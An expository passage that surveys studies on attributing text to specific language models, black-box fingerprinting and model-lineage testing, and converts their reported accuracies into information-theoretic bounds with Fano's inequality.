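Several recent studies test whether an observer who cannot choose the prompts can identify which model wrote a text. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) compares a dozen models and human writers and calls the task "relatively straightforward". Sun and colleagues found the same for five chat systems (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They collected 11,000 answers from each system, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right system 97.1% of the time, so by Fano's inequality an answer carried, on average, at least 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the system.

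With only the first token of each answer, accuracy was still about 50%, which implies at least 0.32 bits of information about which system wrote the answer. The worked example in the previous section allowed at most 0.01 bits per token. The first token exceeds that limit partly because the systems often open their answers in different ways. GPT-4o often began with "certainly", while Claude referred back to "the text".

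Systems that have more in common are harder to tell apart. The same method correctly chose among four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, 59.8% of the time. When Sun and colleagues varied only a single model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, the classifier chose correctly among five temperatures 37.9% of the time. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy guarantees only that the outputs carry at least 0.12 bits of information about the temperature.

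They also altered the texts of the five chat systems to find out where the clues lie:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy | Least information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1% | 2.07 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 1.73 |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 1.60 |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% | 0.94 |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% | 0.50 |
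| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 0.14 |

By the data-processing inequality, none of these alterations can add information about the source. The table suggests that word choice carries much of that information and word order carries little. But 2.07 and 0.50 are both lower bounds, and a better classifier might find more information in the summaries, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much information a summary removes.

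*Beyond Via* (2026) reports lower accuracies for academic abstracts that language models had polished. Its classifier was right about 80–90% of the time when distinguishing two models and about 60% with four. Its use of BERT is unlikely to be the whole reason, since Sun and colleagues' BERT classifier was right 91.1% of the time on five chat systems. Polishing probably keeps much of the original author's wording, so less of the text reflects the model's own habits.

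### Identifying a model by questioning it

A monitor that can question the system may do better than one that only reads its output. Such methods are called fingerprinting, and the black-box versions use only the system's answers. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) searched about 50 candidate questions for a small set that worked well together. A trained classifier using the resulting eight questions identified which of 42 model versions was answering with over 95% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, the eight answers must have carried at least 4.84 bits about the version's identity, or 0.6 bits each on average.

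Asking a model for its name is not enough to identify it. Many models give another model's name, often because their developers trained them on another company's outputs, and an operator can tell a model to use a false name. A false answer can still help if each model gives a different one. Requests for harmful content are also useful because models refuse them in characteristic ways, as are questions that mix several languages. Some questions that reveal little on their own improve identification when combined with others, because the information in an answer depends on what the observer already knows.

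Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, address services whose operators add long hidden instructions to every conversation. Such instructions can change an answer more than the choice of model does. AdaptPrint writes a question that suits the service's subject, then compares the answer with those of known models in three ways:

- Each known model answers the same question.
- Each known model receives the first part of the service's answer and continues it from there.
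- Both the service and the known models answer a follow-up question about the service's first answer.

Li and colleagues guess a system's identity by finding the known model whose texts are most similar to its own in meaning and wording. They tested 12 models behind 18 sets of hidden instructions, with 27 models on the list of possible answers. One opening question and its follow-up identified the model 56–66% of the time. Two such questions gave an average accuracy of 75.5%, and three gave 80.6%. By Fano's inequality, these accuracies imply at least about 1.25, 1.90 and 2.18 bits of information about the model's identity.

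In the same test, LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time, far below its published figure. Li and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, and they designed their method to handle difficulties like the hidden instructions. They also report that a filter for off-topic messages can block fixed questions. It blocked 133 of LLMmap's 144 combinations of question and service, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54.

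One of AdaptPrint's failures shows again that a method can miss information contained in a model's answers. AdaptPrint did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, whose long answers lowered the score for shared wording. A score that ignored the extra length identified this model in 13 of 18 cases, but using that score for every model cut overall accuracy to 32.4%.

### Why the accuracies don't form a ranking

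The next table converts the main results into bits, assuming that each candidate is equally likely to be the true one and that the reported accuracies are exact.

| What the observer had to name | Accuracy | Chance | Bits needed for certainty | Least information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five temperatures of one model | 37.9% | 20% | 2.32 | 0.12 |
| One of nine belief systems | 34.0% | 11% | 3.17 | 0.27 |
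| One of four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| One of 36 agent profiles | 34.0% | 2.8% | 5.17 | 0.86 |
| One of five chat systems | 97.1% | 20% | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| One of 12 hidden models, from a list of 27 | 80.6% | 3.7% | 3.58 | 2.18 |
| One of 42 model versions | 95% | 2.4% | 5.39 | 4.84 |

Two results can guarantee the same amount of information but have different accuracies, simply because the number of candidates differs. An accuracy of 85% on two models and one of 60% on four both guarantee about 0.39 bits, so the two results in *Beyond Via* are much closer than they look. An accuracy of 97.1% on five chat systems guarantees slightly less information than one of 80.6% on the hidden models.

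Measuring results in bits doesn't account for some candidates being more alike than others. The same classifier identified five chat systems almost perfectly but struggled to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5. The length of the record also matters, and one row is based on a single answer while another is based on eight. A result on a list of easily distinguished candidates is therefore weak evidence of how well a monitor would distinguish neighbouring versions of one system.

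The entropy must also match the experiment. AdaptPrint's list had 27 names, but the service used only 12 of those models, so V had log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of entropy. Using 27 in the formula would give 3.13 bits instead of 2.18, almost a bit more than the result guarantees. When Li and colleagues cut the list to the 12 models, accuracy rose to 87.0%. The service's answers contained no more information than before, but the method could no longer name a model the service never used.

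Longer lists of guesses distort the comparison in the other direction. AdaptPrint's five best guesses included the right model 92.1% of the time, while its single best guess was right 80.6% of the time. But the higher rate guarantees only 0.76 bits of information about the model's identity, because a correct list of five still leaves up to 2.32 bits of uncertainty about which of the five is right.

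### Naming a model and checking a claim

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of models picks one even when the correct model isn't on the list. Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data and found that the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's answers to GPT-4o. AdaptPrint can decline to answer when its two best candidates score almost equally. Making this rule stricter rejects more unknown models, but also more correct identifications.

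Checking whether a service runs the model it claims to run is a different task from naming the model, because V has only two values and so at most 1 bit of entropy. Checking lineage is broader, since it means determining whether one model descends from another, possibly after fine-tuning or compression. A method that suits one task can fail at another. Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same model, got only 7.5% right in Li and colleagues' naming test because it often gave many models the same score. LLMmap did much better on that test, but Model Equality Testing does slightly better on a standard lineage test.

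*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* tested whether the token counts that many services report for a prompt can identify related models. If two models split text in the same way, their counts should differ by a constant, so the study scored each pair of models by the share of 30 texts that had the most common difference. On 12 development pairs, a threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated related from unrelated models, but this result disappeared when the study applied the same threshold to 12 new pairs.

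Six of the 12 pairs (50%) gave usable data in all three repetitions. For the others, the services limited the number of requests, refused them or left out the counts. The method recognised two of the four related pairs with usable data, a sensitivity of 50% (95% interval 15% to 85%), and was right about both unrelated pairs. It missed a pair of Qwen 3.8 models and a pair of DeepSeek V4 models. The counts within each of these pairs differed by varying amounts, although the names suggest a common family.

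Applying the reversed inequality to the development pairs would be a mistake, because the study chose the threshold to fit those pairs. The result would be that the counts carry the full bit about whether two models are related. On the new pairs, accuracy averaged 75% over the two classes, which gives 0.19 bits, but six pairs are too few to support even that figure. More development pairs might not have helped, since two models can belong to the same family without splitting text in the same way.

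Other lineage methods change a prompt slightly and observe how the answers change. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroPrint, which replaces words with others of similar meaning to estimate the model's gradient, or how its output responds to small changes in the input. The paper proves, for a simplified single unit of a neural network and under an approximation, that a gradient contains more information about the unit's weight than an output does. But ZeroPrint has to estimate the gradient from outputs, so by the data-processing inequality, the estimate can't contain more information about the model than all those outputs together, although it may be easier to use.

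*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead swaps neighbouring letters in some of the words and checks whether two models' answers shift in the same way. It collects 200 answers from each model and tests 13 source models against 149 possible descendants and unrelated models. A related pair scores higher than an unrelated one 77.6% of the time, compared with 72.0% for ZeroPrint, 66.1% for Model Equality Testing and 63.2% for LLMmap. REEF, a method that reads the models' internal activity, reaches 89.6%, which fits the earlier point that a record of internal activity can add information beyond the answers.

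When SetPrint is limited to wrongly flagging at most 1% of unrelated models, it detects 40.3% of related ones. An auditor checking 1,000 models, 10 of them descended from a protected model, would catch about four of the 10 and wrongly flag about ten others. Han and colleagues did not fix a threshold before measuring the 40.3%, so that result still needs the kind of test that the token counts failed.

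Similar writing doesn't prove that one model descends from another either. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two unrelated models, Llama and Gemma, on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time. These accuracies imply that an answer carried at least 0.91 bits of information about which Qwen copy wrote it, but guarantee only 0.03 bits about whether the fine-tuned Llama or Gemma did. The classifier detected the style of the training data, which a model can acquire without inheriting any weights.
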